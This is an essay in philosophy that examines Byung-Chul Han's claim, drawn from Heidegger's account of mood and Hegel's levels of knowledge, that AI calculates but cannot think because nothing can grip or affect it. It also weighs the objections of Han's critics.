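# Byung-Chul Han's claim that thinking is affective and that AI therefore only calculates

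## Byung-Chul Han, his book Undinge and Heidegger's idea of mood

Byung-Chul Han, a German philosopher born in South Korea, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) calculates but does not think. Han says thinking starts when something in the world moves a person, before that person has any concept of what it is. He calls this *Ergriffenheit*, being gripped or affected. He argues that nothing can grip an AI system in this way, so it never begins to think, however fast it works. In *the idiots revolution*, Han (2023) writes, "The first thought image is goosebumps," and argues that AI cannot think because it cannot get them.

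Han first published the claim in German in 2021, in *Undinge*, a short book about smartphones, selfies and the disappearance of things, with one chapter on AI. The claim rests mostly on the work of Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), the German philosopher on whom Han wrote a doctoral thesis. Han's reference to goosebumps seems sentimental unless the reader knows that it draws on Heidegger's theory of how anyone comes to have a world to think about.

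### Han's career and his first book

Han studied metallurgy at Korea University in Seoul before moving to Germany at 22. By his own account, he spoke no German and had read almost no philosophy when he arrived. He then studied philosophy, German literature and Catholic theology in Freiburg and Munich. He received his doctorate from Freiburg in 1994 with a thesis on *Stimmung*, or mood, in Heidegger, which he turned into a book, *Heideggers Herz* ("Heidegger's Heart").

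The 2021 claim about AI grew out of that early work. Morán Roa, in *Las cuestiones fundamentales de «El corazón de Heidegger»*, reads the thesis as the groundwork for nearly everything Han wrote later. In it, Han already treats mood as the basic trait of thinking and the heart as its organ, and he already describes goosebumps as the sign that something foreign has broken in on a person. He also already opposes relating to things by reckoning, securing and economising, and contrasts this with a mood of reserve or shyness before them. Han therefore held both parts of the later claim, that thinking needs mood and that calculation is something else, about 25 years before *Undinge*.

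Morán Roa finds that Han was hostile to G. W. F. Hegel's dialectic in the 1990s, on the ground that it absorbs whatever is different into one closed whole, but became more sympathetic from about 2010. In his 2021 chapter on AI, Han takes his standard of real knowledge from Hegel, which he is unlikely to have done when he wrote *Heideggers Herz*.

Han later taught in Basel, Karlsruhe and Berlin, and traded his academic style for a popular one. According to Wyllie and Knepper's *Five Ways to Read Byung-Chul Han*, he has published about a book a year for thirty years, many of them under a hundred pages. The best known is *The Burnout Society* (2010), about people who exhaust themselves pursuing their own projects. In 2025 Han won Spain's Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities, and the awards' *Byung-Chul Han* (2025) introduces him as one of the most prominent living philosophers.

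Han's popular style makes his claims harder to test. Wyllie and Knepper point out that he defends overstatement on principle, because he thinks a theory should draw a sharp distinction within a mass of information, even if that means simplifying. Whyman, in *Ghost of the Jukebox*, a review of the English edition, is less patient and calls the book a "terse cultural-theoretical sermon". Both descriptions fit the AI chapter. Han writes there that AI is deaf, has no heart and is without world, but he mostly leaves the reasons to the philosophers he quotes, so readers have to look for them in those philosophers' work.

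### What Undinge is about

Ullstein published *Undinge* (Han, 2021) in Berlin. Two translations came out the following year, Daniel Steuer's into English as *Non-things* (Han, 2022), published by Polity, and Rafael Rodrigues Garcia's into Brazilian Portuguese as *Não-coisas* (Han, 2022). The art and fashion magazine *Purple* ran the opening of the AI chapter as an essay in its autumn and winter 2023 issue. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the original book but before the essay. Han therefore wrote about AI with big data and smart homes in mind, while readers of *Purple* were bound to think of a machine that answers in fluent sentences.

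The book opens with Yoko Ogawa's novel *The Memory Police*, set on an island where things such as ribbons, bells, stamps and birds gradually vanish, along with people's memories of them. Han sees the same happening today, with information rather than police pushing things aside. He takes the word "non-things" for information from the media theorist Vilém Flusser. From Hannah Arendt he takes the idea that things steady a human life, because a person who changes from day to day still comes home to the same chair and table. Information can't provide that stability, since it depends on surprise and is stale within hours.

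Han brings up AI before the chapter devoted to it. He writes that devices in the smart home take over every concern of the person who lives there, and that the aim of the whole digital order is a life without care. This is a pointed claim in a Heideggerian book, because Heidegger holds that human existence consists in care (*Sorge*). Han does not wholly oppose the development, and grants that digital technology frees people from drudgery.

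The chapter on AI is a few pages long and is the fifth of eight, between one on selfies and one on how things look back at us. Han's notes cite Heidegger eleven times, Hegel three times, Gilles Deleuze twice and Hubert Dreyfus twice. Dreyfus, an American philosopher who used Heidegger's ideas to criticize the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, is the only one of the four who wrote about computers at any length. Han cites no computer science research or experiments.

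### Mood as what opens the world

*Stimmung* is the everyday German word for a mood and also for the tuning of an instrument. In section 29 of *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger uses it as a technical term for the attunement through which the world as a whole already matters to someone.

Two people are sitting in the same hospital waiting room. One is anxious about a test result, and so watches the door to the consulting room, listens for the nurse's footsteps in the corridor, and doesn't notice the magazines. The other has only come to drive a friend home, and is bored. This person pays no special attention to the door, but keeps noticing the clock and the magazines, none of which seem worth picking up. For each of them, some things in the room mattered from the start and others did not, rather than the room first seeming neutral and a feeling being added afterward. Whatever they go on to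 notice, ask or work out starts from what already matters to them.

Heidegger concludes from cases like this that mood has always already opened up a person's being in the world as a whole, and that the person can direct attention to anything in particular only because of this. Han quotes Heidegger's sentence on this in the AI chapter and builds on it. On this view, mood comes before attention, and so before concepts and judgements, and it concerns the whole situation, whereas a perception or a belief concerns some item in it.

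This is why Heidegger does not regard moods as private feelings. He writes that a mood comes over us from neither outside nor inside. Ratcliffe, in *Stimmung*, explains mood as a sense of being part of a world. A person has this sense before distinguishing self from surroundings, and every perception and every thought about external things presupposes it. On this view, someone with no mood at all would not find themselves in a world, and so would not be a detached and accurate observer of it.

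Heidegger holds that mood is necessary for human thought, and not merely a regular companion of it, because pure looking could never discover that something is threatening. A thermometer registers heat but not danger, which exists only for a being with something to lose. In *Heidegger on Being Affected*, Withy (2024) explains that things can matter to us because, in attunements such as fear and hope, they show up as good or bad for what we are pursuing. An engineer may find that this account covers more than Heidegger intended, since a program with a goal can also sort its inputs into helpful and harmful ones. Han replies, though only in a single sentence, that the whole from which thinking begins takes in more than the goals that guide an AI system. The anxious patient wants a good result, but the waiting room also looks as it does because that result has a place in a life that is at stake,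 and nobody has written that life down as an objective.

Heidegger distinguishes fear from anxiety (*Angst*), though ordinary speech blurs the two. Fear has an object, so the patient is, strictly speaking, afraid. Thomson (2025), in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI*, gives the example of fearing an approaching bear, and contrasts it with anxiety, which is about nothing in particular and leaves a person no longer at home in a once familiar world. Heidegger was most interested in such encompassing moods, above all anxiety and deep boredom. He also came to think that a basic mood (*Grundstimmung*) can set the direction of a whole way of thinking, as wonder did for Plato and doubt for Descartes. Han adopts this history and argues that AI has no place in it, because AI has no mood to start from.

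Heidegger tries to describe what being in a world is like, and readers check his description against their own experience. This makes a good case that human thinking begins in mood. It gives less support to the claim that nothing could think in any other way, which Han needs for his argument about AI.

### Calculative and reflective thinking

Heidegger's second contribution is the word "calculation", by which he means more than arithmetic. In 1951 he resumed lecturing at Freiburg after a teaching ban that followed his support for the Nazi regime. He gave the course published as *What Is Called Thinking?*, in which he told students that the most thought-provoking thing in a thought-provoking time "is that we are still not thinking". The German adjective for "thought-provoking", *bedenklich*, also means "worrying", and Thomson takes Heidegger to mean both that the state of the world is alarming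 and that the alarm itself gives people something to think about.

Four years later Heidegger explained the contrast to a general audience, in an address for the 175th birthday of Conradin Kreutzer, a composer from his home town of Messkirch. *Martin Heideggers Festrede Gelassenheit* (Denker 2020) dates the occasion to 30 October 1955. In the address, translated in Heidegger's *Discourse on Thinking*, he says that people think calculatively whenever they plan, research or organise. They reckon with given conditions and with purposes they have already settled on, so they can count on definite results. Calculative thinking needs neither numbers nor a computer. People thinking this way look for ever more promising and more economical possibilities, and never stop to collect themselves. Reflective thinking ("meditative" in the English translation) is concerned instead with the meaning of what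 is going on. It has no immediate use, takes practice and requires waiting, as a farmer waits to see whether the seed will come up. Heidegger told the audience that anyone, not only philosophers, can do it by dwelling on what lies closest.

In his address, Heidegger counts the far-reaching plans and passionate research of his time as calculation, and he calls such thought indispensable. The boundary he draws between calculation and other thinking runs through human life, with most of science and business on the calculating side. Saying that a machine calculates, in this sense, therefore doesn't set a low limit on what it can achieve. Han concedes that AI calculates fast, but he should probably concede a good deal more than speed.

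In 1955 Heidegger also describes calculation as one of two kinds of *thinking*, "each justified and needed in its own way", whereas for Han calculation is not thinking at all. Han has a precedent in the lectures of 1951, where Heidegger says outright that science does not think. But Heidegger was talking about people, including physicists and the students in front of him. If "AI does not think" is meant in the same sense, it does not distinguish AI from them. Han needs mood to make that distinction, because a physicist can be gripped by something and, in Han's view, a machine cannot.

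In the address, Heidegger also mentions the fear that atomic energy might break loose and destroy everything, but he expects engineers to master it. He considers it a far greater danger that people might be so dazzled by technology that they come to accept calculation as the only way to think, and he believes this danger threatens precisely when the risk of a third world war has passed. His remedy is *Gelassenheit*, or releasement, which means using technical devices while remaining able to let go of them at any time. He considers it foolish to attack technology blindly. Han applies the warning about this greater danger to AI almost unchanged, and fears above all that humans will make their own thinking like the machine's.

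### Three questions to keep apart

Han's short sentences tend to run together three questions, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others where they were.

To think in Han's sense, an AI would have to be affected by the world and from there open a new view of it. Solving even a very hard problem would not be enough.

A capability claim says which tasks an AI system can or cannot perform, and anyone can check it by giving the system the task. Heidegger counts so much as calculation that the statement "AI calculates" does not by itself imply anything about what AI can do. Han also makes claims that sound like limits on performance and could turn out false, for instance that AI only chooses among options given in advance and cannot bring about anything new.

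Han most fears the harm to people who start to think like machines, which could happen even if every AI system worked exactly as intended. He says almost nothing in the chapter about the separate worry that AI systems might act against their users' wishes or break things. A machine without moods might still threaten people, just as atomic energy threatened Heidegger's audience without being able to think.

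## The argument that thinking begins in being affected

Han starts the AI chapter with a claim about people and reaches his conclusion about machines by the fifth sentence. In the translation that Purple Magazine printed, he writes that the affective "is essential to human thinking", and two sentences later that AI is "incapable of thinking, for the very reason that it cannot get goosebumps". Han drops the word "human" from the second claim. If being affected is essential only to the way humans think, a machine might think in some other way, so he needs a reason for dropping it. Any reason he has must be in the next few pages, where he explains what being affected is, mostly in Heidegger's words.

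### How Han gets from goosebumps to Eros

Han calls thinking "analogue" in the older sense of "corresponding". He doesn't mean that it uses smoothly varying signals, so building an analogue chip would not answer his argument. The German verb for "correspond", *entsprechen*, contains *sprechen*, "to speak", and for Han, to think is to answer something that has spoken first. Suppose a woman clearing out her dead father's flat finds a shopping list in his handwriting and stops. The list moves her before she has judged it important, and she only afterwards asks herself why she can't throw it away. Han would say that her thinking begins when she stops.

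The list affects her because of everything that surrounds it, including the flat, her father's habits and the years she did not visit. Han next claims that thinking starts from a whole of this kind before it turns to any single item, and that mood opens up this whole. He takes this from Heidegger, but where Heidegger says that a mood opens up the world, Han says that the mood *is* the world. Read literally, this is hard to believe, since a patient who gets good news in a waiting room is still in the same room after her mood changes. Also, if mood and world are one thing, then "AI has no mood" and "AI has no world" mean the same thing, and Han can't use either as a reason for the other. He is better off with Heidegger's weaker claim.

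Han adds that being attuned (*Gestimmt-sein*) comes before being conscious (*Bewusst-sein*). His argument therefore rests on attunement, which he thinks consciousness presupposes, rather than on the familiar complaint that computers lack consciousness.

Han then plays on two more German verbs, *ergreifen* (to grip or seize) and *begreifen* (to grasp with the mind), the source of *Begriff* (concept). He argues that the world has to grip a person before the person can grasp anything. For support, he cites a lecture course from the winter of 1929–30 in which Heidegger defines philosophizing as conceptual questioning that comes from being gripped.

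That is a definition of philosophy, though, and Han is talking about thinking in general. In other passages he quotes nearby, Heidegger discusses "essential thinking" and what makes a philosophy truly alive. The sentence about mood from *Being and Time* is broader and covers every case of directing attention to something, including working out a train connection. Han treats these passages as if they made one point. If thinking requires only being in some mood, then a bored clerk thinks all day. But most people hardly ever think if it requires being gripped in the way that starts a philosophy, and Han's distinction would then separate a few humans from everyone else, rather than humans from machines.

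Han says that *Geist*, the German word for spirit or mind, originally meant being outside oneself, as someone gripped by strong feeling is. The etymology is credible (English "aghast" has the same root), but it is only evidence of what speakers once associated with the mind. Han says that AI is never outside itself. It may calculate very fast, but it has no spirit, and being gripped would only disturb its calculating. This concedes a good deal, because if being gripped disturbs calculation, a machine that can't be gripped should calculate better than people do, and Heidegger's idea of calculation includes most of science.

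Han then quotes from Heidegger's lecture *What Is Philosophy?*, in which thinking listens to the voice of being and takes its mood from it. The passage depends on a kinship between the German words *Stimme* (voice), *bestimmen* (to determine) and *Stimmung* (mood) that is lost in English. Han says AI is deaf to this voice, so nothing tunes it. He had earlier applied the image to people, writing in *The Expulsion of the Other* that the noise of communication and the flurry of data make *us* deaf to the truth (Han, 2016). People deafened by noise may hear again once it is quiet, and Han can point to times and places where they did. But when he calls a machine deaf, he means that it could never hear. That claim needs a different kind of support, and he gives none beyond applying the image to machines instead of people.

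Han writes that a basic mood works like gravity and gathers words and concepts around it. Without one, Heidegger says, there is only a forced clatter of concepts and empty words. This sounds like a prediction about the texts a machine would write, and as a prediction it has failed, since language models can now sustain an argument over many pages. Han could fairly reply that Heidegger's word is "empty", and that a text can be coherent and still be empty, like a funeral speech by someone who never met the deceased. But the mourners may not be able to tell this from the speech, and Han would then no longer be describing a limit on what the machine can write.

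In Heidegger's history of basic moods, wonder set the direction for Plato and doubt for Descartes. Heidegger adds, in the passage Han quotes, that Descartes' doubt leads to a mood of confidence that absolute certainty is always within reach. He says this confidence remains the pathos of modern philosophy and so its *archē*, its beginning. Han infers that pathos is the beginning of thinking as such. He calls AI apathetic in the literal sense, without pathos, and says that it "calculates."

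Heidegger's example is awkward for this inference. The trust in certainty he describes is the mood of people who calculate, and in the same lecture he says that even the coldness of calculation is a way of being attuned. So a human bookkeeper calculates in a mood. Either a machine without moods does not calculate in Heidegger's sense, or calculating can happen with or without a mood, in which case perhaps thinking can too. Han doesn't address this problem. His best answer may be that machines have no moods themselves but carry out procedures that people devised in a mood of confidence.

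Han also says that AI has no heart, meaning that it has no access to horizons that a person senses without seeing them clearly. Following Heidegger again, he insists that such an inkling has its own clarity and firmness and is not just a preliminary step toward knowledge. It opens the hall in which everything knowable still lies hidden. This is close to something working scientists would recognize, the hunch that one approach to a problem will work and another won't. Such a hunch can be right or wrong, and it affects results.

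After the passages on Hegel, Han adds Eros. Plato makes desire a condition of thinking, and Heidegger, in a letter to his wife, writes that the beat of this god's wings touches him whenever he takes an essential step in thought and ventures onto untrodden ground. Han comments that data and information do not seduce. Mood explains how anything matters to a person, and Eros is supposed to explain why she pursues something she does not yet have. *Why Is Digital Freedom Making Us Exhausted and Sad?* (Elmore, 2026), a review of Han's latest book in The New Atlantis, shows how much of his other writing centers on the same desire. It describes eros in Han as a movement of the soul beyond itself, in which the soul stops grasping and lets something take hold of it, so Eros, like mood, is a form of being gripped.

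### Pain in *The Palliative Society*

A year before *Undinge*, Han published a harsher version of the argument, based on pain rather than mood. *The Palliative Society* came out in German in 2020, during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and describes a society so afraid of pain that it will give up almost anything to avoid it. Techacharoenrungrueang (2022) quotes its central sentence in *The palliative society*, a review of the English edition: "only what is living, what is capable of experiencing pain, can think". Han applies this directly to AI, which he considers a computing machine. He holds that deep learning may give it intelligence, but that only pain turns intelligence into mind.

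Han argues that intelligence sorts what is already there. González Martínez (2022), in *La sociedad paliativa*, reports that Han takes the word "intelligence" to mean "choosing between", and so denies that it can produce anything wholly different. He thinks pain can, because it breaks up a person's familiar view of things. For example, someone who learns that a close friend has been lying to her for years has to reconsider every dinner and holiday they shared, each of which now means something different. She did not choose this new view from a set of options, and she would not have reached it if the news had not affected her. Pérez Silvestro (2023), in *La sociedad paliativa*, says that for Han, pain separates an experience that changes a person from an episode she merely lives through.

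For Han, pain is more than a sensation. Kugelmann (2022), in *The Palliative Society*, lists a mode of truth and a revelation of being among the things Han takes it to be. A dental patient who keeps thinking after the anaesthetic takes effect is therefore no counterexample to his claim, but this broad sense of pain also makes the claim harder to check. If "pain" covers any moment in which reality resists what a person believed, then a failed experiment is painful by definition, and it is unclear whether it still counts when the experimenter doesn't mind the failure.

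The goosebumps also come from this book, where Han quotes the philosopher Theodor W. Adorno as calling them the "first aesthetic image". Han says that they express the breaking in of the Other, and that a consciousness which can no longer shudder has turned into a thing. Adorno was writing about art, and in *Aesthetic Theory* he made a comparison, *as if* goosebumps were the first aesthetic image. Han already leaves out the "as if" in the pain book, and in *Undinge* he also replaces "aesthetic image" with "thought image". He thus turns Adorno's description of our response to art into a condition for all thinking, without arguing for the change. The passage does make clear that goosebumps stand for contact with something a person did not make and cannot control.

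Han's argument changes depending on whether it rests on mood or on pain. Everyone is always in some mood, but pain comes and goes, so the pain version fits the rare thoughts that overturn something and explains little about other thoughts. It also requires the thinker to be alive, a condition missing from the AI chapter. This makes it easy to exclude machines, since hardly anyone thinks a language model is alive. But Han must then explain why only living things can find their beliefs painfully overturned. The obvious explanation is that only living things can lose something that matters to them, which would bring him back to Heidegger and mood.

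### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the affective part of the AI chapter looks like this:

1. Whoever thinks starts from a whole in which things already matter, and only then turns to particular things and forms concepts of them.
2. Only a mood opens such a whole.
3. Only a being that the world can grip is ever in a mood.
4. Nothing can grip an AI system, because a system of this kind has only data and information to go on, and being gripped lies beyond their reach.
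5. Therefore no AI system thinks.

The conclusion follows from the four premises. Cases like the waiting room and the shopping list support the first three, but only for human beings.

Premise 4, the only one about AI, is the weakest. Han states it in half a sentence, when he says that the capacity to be affected lies outside what data and information can capture. Even if he is right, this shows only that a description of being gripped is not the same as being gripped. A hospital's records of a patient's pain, for example, do not hurt, however detailed they are. It does not follow that a system that works by processing signals can't be gripped, because the patient's nervous system processes signals too, and an observer could record all of them as data. Han would have to explain what the patient has and the machine lacks. He might say a body, a life, or something at stake, and each would be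 a serious answer, but he gives none in the chapter.

In the 1929–30 course from which Han quotes, Heidegger says that a stone is worldless, an animal poor in world, and a human being world-forming. Han writes that AI is worldless, which puts it in the same category as the stone. That comparison made good sense for the database software he seems to have had in mind. But a present-day AI agent, unlike a stone, changes much of what it does in response to what it encounters. It is probably still worldless in Heidegger's sense, but comparing it to a stone no longer makes that obvious. The animal, which Heidegger found much harder to classify, may be a more useful comparison.

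### Definition, cause or value

The meaning of the conclusion depends on what Han means by "essential" when he says that the affective is essential to thinking. He may mean that the affective is part of what the word "thinking" means, that a thinker cannot think without it, or that it is what makes thinking worthwhile.

If Han's claim is a definition, his conclusion follows immediately. Thinking includes being moved, nothing moves an AI system, so an AI system does not think. Han often writes as though this were all he meant, for example when he speaks of thinking "in the emphatic sense". Now suppose that an AI system found a new way of looking at an old question, and that specialists took it up and built on it. By the definition, this would not be thinking, however often it happened, because the conclusion does not depend on what the system does. Similarly, a printer cannot produce a handwritten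 letter, because such a letter is by definition written by hand, but we learn nothing from this about how good the printer's letters are.

Han would object that he did not make the definition up. Some definitions record a discovery. Chemists define gold by its atomic number, and they rightly say that pyrite is not gold, though it looks similar. Perhaps calculation likewise resembles thinking without being thinking. But the comparison helps Han only up to a point. Gold's atomic number explains its other properties, such as its weight and the fact that it does not rust, so a jeweller can tell gold from pyrite without knowing any atomic physics. To define thinking in the same way, being affected would have to explain some difference in what thinkers can do. Han would then be making a causal claim, which a string of counterexamples could refute.

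Han's sentence can be read as a causal claim that people can't think, or can't think well, unless something moves them. This claim is empirical, and studies of people with impaired emotions or bodily feedback bear on it. Even if it is true of people, it doesn't follow that machines also need to be moved in order to think. People need sleep to keep their memories in order, for example, but a hard disk doesn't. To extend the claim to all possible thinkers, Han would have to show that being affected does something in thinking that nothing else could do.

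A mood makes some things stand out and others recede, so a person can notice the door without first considering everything in the room. If nothing but a mood could do this, a machine without moods couldn't tell which facts were relevant, and it would be useless in any situation where nobody had picked them out for it beforehand. Dreyfus argued along these lines against the AI of his day, and Han borrows from him without repeating the reasoning.

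Of the three claims, only this causal one, widened from humans to every thinker, implies anything about what AI can do. Anyone who holds it should expect AI systems to fail where people rely on being gripped: in noticing unprompted that a question is worth asking, in following a hunch through a long stretch of work, and in giving up a way of looking at a problem once it stops being fruitful. These are claims about capability, so a system can prove them wrong by succeeding. If one does, Han must either admit that the work can be done without affect, and give up the wider claim, or say that the system must have been affected after all, and give up premise 4.

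Han's best reply is that he relied on Heidegger's analysis rather than generalizing from human psychology. That analysis applies to any being for which things matter, whatever its species, and holds that such a being is always already in a mood. On this view, Han was entitled to leave out the word "human" because he meant every thinker.

This is a fair reading of Heidegger. But if a machine reliably picks out what is relevant, either things matter to it in the required sense or it can do this without their mattering, and Heidegger's analysis does not include a way to find out which.

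Taken as a claim about value, the sentence means that thinking is worth having because it starts from being moved. If the woman with the shopping list had hired a clearance firm, the flat would have been just as empty by the evening, but she would have missed the hour in which she understood something about her father. No success of AI counts against this, since even a firm that cleared flats perfectly wouldn't give her that hour. The claim also isn't about what machines can do, and it would remain true if they did think. It does support Han's warning, near the end of his discussion, that people may make their thinking like the machine's, because those who care only about the empty flat will see no reason to do the thinking themselves.

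Han moves between three kinds of claim without marking the change. When he says that AI is deaf and heartless, he seems to be defining thinking. When he says that thought without a basic mood lacks the structure that organizes it, he is making a claim about causes. In the passages on pain and Eros, he is mostly praising a kind of thinking that he fears people are losing. A reader who agrees with the praise may believe that Han has also shown what machines can't do.

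### Assertion and the "haiku effect"

Zamora Bonilla (2022), Han's harshest academic critic, says there is no argument to reconstruct. In *El infierno de Byung-Chul Han*, he writes that Han's books contain almost no argumentation. He finds very short, often brilliant sentences set side by side, occasionally supported by a quotation from someone with a similar opinion. He compares Han to a cartoonist or a rapper, for whom an opinion is part of a recognizable style and needs no justification.

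Zamora Bonilla also checks some of Han's claims. In *The Burnout Society* (2010), Han says that the age of viruses is over and that depression and other "neuronal" illnesses define the new century. The COVID-19 pandemic began ten years later. Against the second claim, Zamora Bonilla points out that the world's suicide rate fell from 16 per 100,000 people in the early 1990s to 10 in 2017, while in South Korea, where Han grew up, it roughly doubled. Suicide is an indirect measure of depression, so this doesn't refute Han outright, but it suggests that he may have generalized from South Korea to the world, and that a claim can be doubtful even when many readers find it self-evident.

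Han does not deny that he writes this way. In *I Practise Philosophy as Art*, a 2021 interview with the magazine *ArtReview*, he asks why anyone should write a thousand pages if a few words can enlighten the world, and quotes two haiku. He says his own writing uses a "haiku effect": "I say: It-is-so." The translator calls the result an "evidence effect", but the German word *Evidenz* means obviousness, not proof, so Han is claiming that readers see the thing for themselves once he has said it. He accepts that more artists than philosophers read him, and says that he may be practising philosophy as art.

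This defence is better than it sounds. Heidegger, too, describes more than he deduces. If Han is right that thinking begins in mood, a writer who wants to make people think should begin by affecting their mood, not by stating premises. Elmore, who admires the books, says that they think "in movements rather than arguments". *The Power of Pain*, a sympathetic First Things essay on *The Palliative Society*, similarly says that Han illuminates by flashes and that what he exposes is often recognizable.

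But readers can recognize a description as true only if they have experienced something like it. They can test a sentence about anxiety in a waiting room against waiting rooms they have sat in, but they can't test "AI cannot be gripped" that way, because no reader has ever been an AI system. The haiku effect may therefore support the first three premises for human beings, but it can't support the fourth, which needs either a theory of what being gripped consists in or an examination of the machines. The formula also has the limitation that Han criticizes in the AI chapter, where he calls correlation a primitive form of knowledge because it shows only that something is so, never why.

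Other critics object less to the lack of argument than to the pairs of opposites. Morán Roa (2024), in *El fondo de precariedad como negatividad inherente al neoliberalismo*, criticizes what he calls Han's "binomial dialectic". Han describes present-day society as all positivity, with nothing left that resists or hurts, and Morán Roa answers that insecurity is neoliberalism's inherent negative side. The AI chapter similarly sets thinking, mood, heart and Eros against calculation, data and intelligence. This division has no place for human bookkeepers, who calculate and also have moods, or for a machine that had something like a mood. *La tecnología digital en la filosofía de Byung-Chul Han*, a master's thesis in philosophy, calls for an explanation of a related step, from Han's personal understanding of digital technology to conclusions about what that technology really does, which many of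 his commentators accept without checking. The thesis still credits him with a contribution to the debate.

Han also has defenders in the universities. Mollisi (2021), in *La società senza dolore*, a review of the pain book in an Italian philosophy journal, complains that many people stubbornly treat Han as a cultured journalist or a popularizer, and thinks the book might secure him a key place in current philosophical debate. Nowak (2026), in *„Czas rzeczy minął*, an article on Han and the disappearance of things, counts him among the more important media theorists now writing. But The Nation's *The Limits of Understanding the Pandemic Philosophically* places the pain book somewhere between "genuine insight and banal truisms". Baier, in *Als wir noch unter Bäumen saßen …*, a German review of Han's 2023 book on the crisis of storytelling, finds that it offers specialists in narrative hardly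 anything new, but adds that Han wrote it for the interested public. Similarly, the AI chapter will teach a computer scientist nothing about AI, though it may teach a reader who has never heard of Heidegger a good deal about moods.

Critics also complain that Han repeats himself. Zamora Bonilla proposes shuffling the chapters of Han's last ten or fifteen books into new volumes, and doubts that anyone who did not already know them would notice. Han answers in *The Tonality of Thought*, which Polity published in English in April 2026. The book collects three lectures he gave in Porto, Lisbon and Leipzig in April 2023. According to Planeta de Libros' *The Conference Trilogy*, the Leipzig lecture was also a concert, with the pianist Sharon Prushansky. Rappolt, in *‘The Tonality of Thought’ by Byung-Chul Han, Reviewed*, quotes Han as saying that "my books are not repetitions" but "variations",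 like those Bach wrote on a single theme. Rappolt hears aphorisms "spun out like mantras". He also reports that Han loves German as a poetic language and hates English as an economic one. Han's evidence includes the German word for a grand piano, *Flügel*, which means "wing", but Rappolt calls the evidence selective.

These lectures contain Han's latest account of how he himself thinks. Elmore reports that on most mornings he plays the aria from the *Goldberg Variations* on the Steinway in his Berlin flat. By his own count he walks between the piano and his desk twenty times a day, and he goes back to Bach whenever he has no words. At the piano he lets thinking take place more than he directs it, and he greets the thoughts that arrive with a quiet *grazie*. "For me, thinking is thanking," he says, repeating Heidegger's play on *denken* and *danken*. His routine is a daily practice of correspondence,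 in which he answers what comes to him.

Many people who write or do research for a living will recognize Han's description of thoughts as visitors. His report is some evidence that human thinking involves more than effort and planning, and that a mood he can bring about with music makes thoughts more likely to come. It is weaker evidence about where those thoughts come from. A thought that seems to arrive from outside may be the product of a great deal of work in the brain that Han doesn't notice, and some of that work may well be calculation. Han could answer that this makes no difference, because thinking is what happens when he lets the thought in, and a machine has nobody inside to do that. He would then be relying on premise 4 again.

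Elmore also quotes Han as saying that people today lack "counterparts", things and persons that resist them, and so keep falling back on themselves, which "makes us worldless, that is, depressive". In the AI chapter of *Undinge*, worldlessness sets AI apart from human beings. In this remark, it is a condition that people can slide into, and presumably recover from. A depressed person may still do her accounts, write a competent report and beat most of her friends at chess. If depression is what worldlessness looks like in a human being, then worldlessness is compatible with a great deal of competent work, and Han can't infer from a machine's worldlessness that it will be bad at anything in particular.

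## The argument that AI has no concepts and produces nothing new

For about two pages halfway through the AI chapter, Han turns from mood to knowledge. He argues that big data promises complete knowledge but delivers only the most primitive kind, because data miners learn that things go together and never why. He says AI stays at that level. In his view, it has no concepts, so it never grasps the whole to which its results belong, and it brings nothing new into the world. A reader who doubts his premise that nothing can move a machine could still accept this argument. It is also easier to test, because someone who knows why a thing happens can usually do more with that knowledge than someone who knows only that it happens.

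### Hegel's levels of knowledge, with an example

Han ranks knowledge in four levels: correlation, causation, reciprocity and concept. He takes them from the first part of Hegel's *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences* and illustrates them only with the letters A, B and C.

Suppose the school has 100 six-year-olds and 100 ten-year-olds. Ten of the younger children and 90 of the older ones wear large shoes. Whatever their shoe size, a fifth of the younger children and four fifths of the older ones read fluently. Someone who records only shoes and reading will find that 74 of the 100 children in large shoes read fluently (2 younger and 72 older), compared with 26 of the 100 in small shoes. A visitor could use this correlation to guess which children can read, but the head teacher can't learn from it whether larger shoes would help children read.

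To do that, she needs to know about causes. If she gave large shoes to children picked at random, about half of them would read fluently, and so would about half of the rest, because shoes don't affect reading. Children with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more lessons. If she instead gives a random half of the school twenty minutes of extra reading a day, and by the end of term 60 of those 100 children read fluently, compared with 50 of the others, then practice is a cause of fluency.

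The school librarian then notices that fluency also leads to more practice, so the relation between the two is one of reciprocity. Children who have become fluent borrow four books a month instead of two, and the extra practice makes them more fluent still.

Hegel thinks that anyone who stops here still hasn't understood either side. His example is Sparta. Someone can correctly explain the Spartans' customs by their constitution, and their constitution by their customs, without grasping the way of life to which both belonged. At the school, the concept might be that of becoming a reader, someone who turns to print to find out what she wants to know. Practice helps such a child because she is following a story, and fluency leads to more practice because the next story takes less effort to read. The concept also gives us a reason, which the figures do not, to expect that reciting lists of nonsense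 syllables for twenty minutes a day would help less than reading stories, even though the timetable would show the same amount of practice.

Han calls the concept "C" and says that it comprehends A and B. Hegel's C is the whole of which A and B are parts, or "moments", not a third item beside them. Age, by contrast, is a separate item that explains why two others go together because it is their common cause, and knowing it is still causal knowledge.

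Han also adapts Hegel more than he admits. In the *Encyclopaedia*, causality comes after the relation of a substance to its changing properties, which Han replaces with correlation. He then says that a correlation is merely probable, whereas a cause makes its effect necessary. This is the wrong way to distinguish them, because something is a cause if changing it changes something else. In the school example, extra practice is a cause even though most children who got it read no better for it. A correlation can also be perfect without either thing causing the other.

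### An argument first aimed at data mining

Han had published most of this passage seven years earlier in *Psychopolitik* (2014), as a reply to Chris Anderson, the editor of *WIRED*. In 2008 Anderson had announced the "end of theory", arguing that with enough data, companies could track what people do and ignore why. Han replied that Hegel would have regarded this supposed omniscience as absolute ignorance. He compared the excitement about data to the eighteenth century's enthusiasm for statistics, when one writer took the steady surplus of boys among British births as proof of divine providence. He also argued that data miners calculate averages and so miss the unlikely events that shape history.

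Anderson's slogan still had critics a decade later. In *Endlose Theorie*, an article in a German sociology journal, Fuhrmann (2023) describes algorithmic knowledge as operating outside meaning and favouring patterns of communication that have already worked. This view is close to Han's but does not draw on Hegel.

In *Undinge*, Han reuses the Hegel passage and extends its conclusion to AI, though his premises are still about data mining. They are persuasive against Anderson, and they fit a supermarket's program that finds which products people often buy together. But Han gives no reason to think that every AI system works this way, and by 2021 many did not. For instance, a program that learns a game by trying moves and seeing what follows does more than collect correlations.

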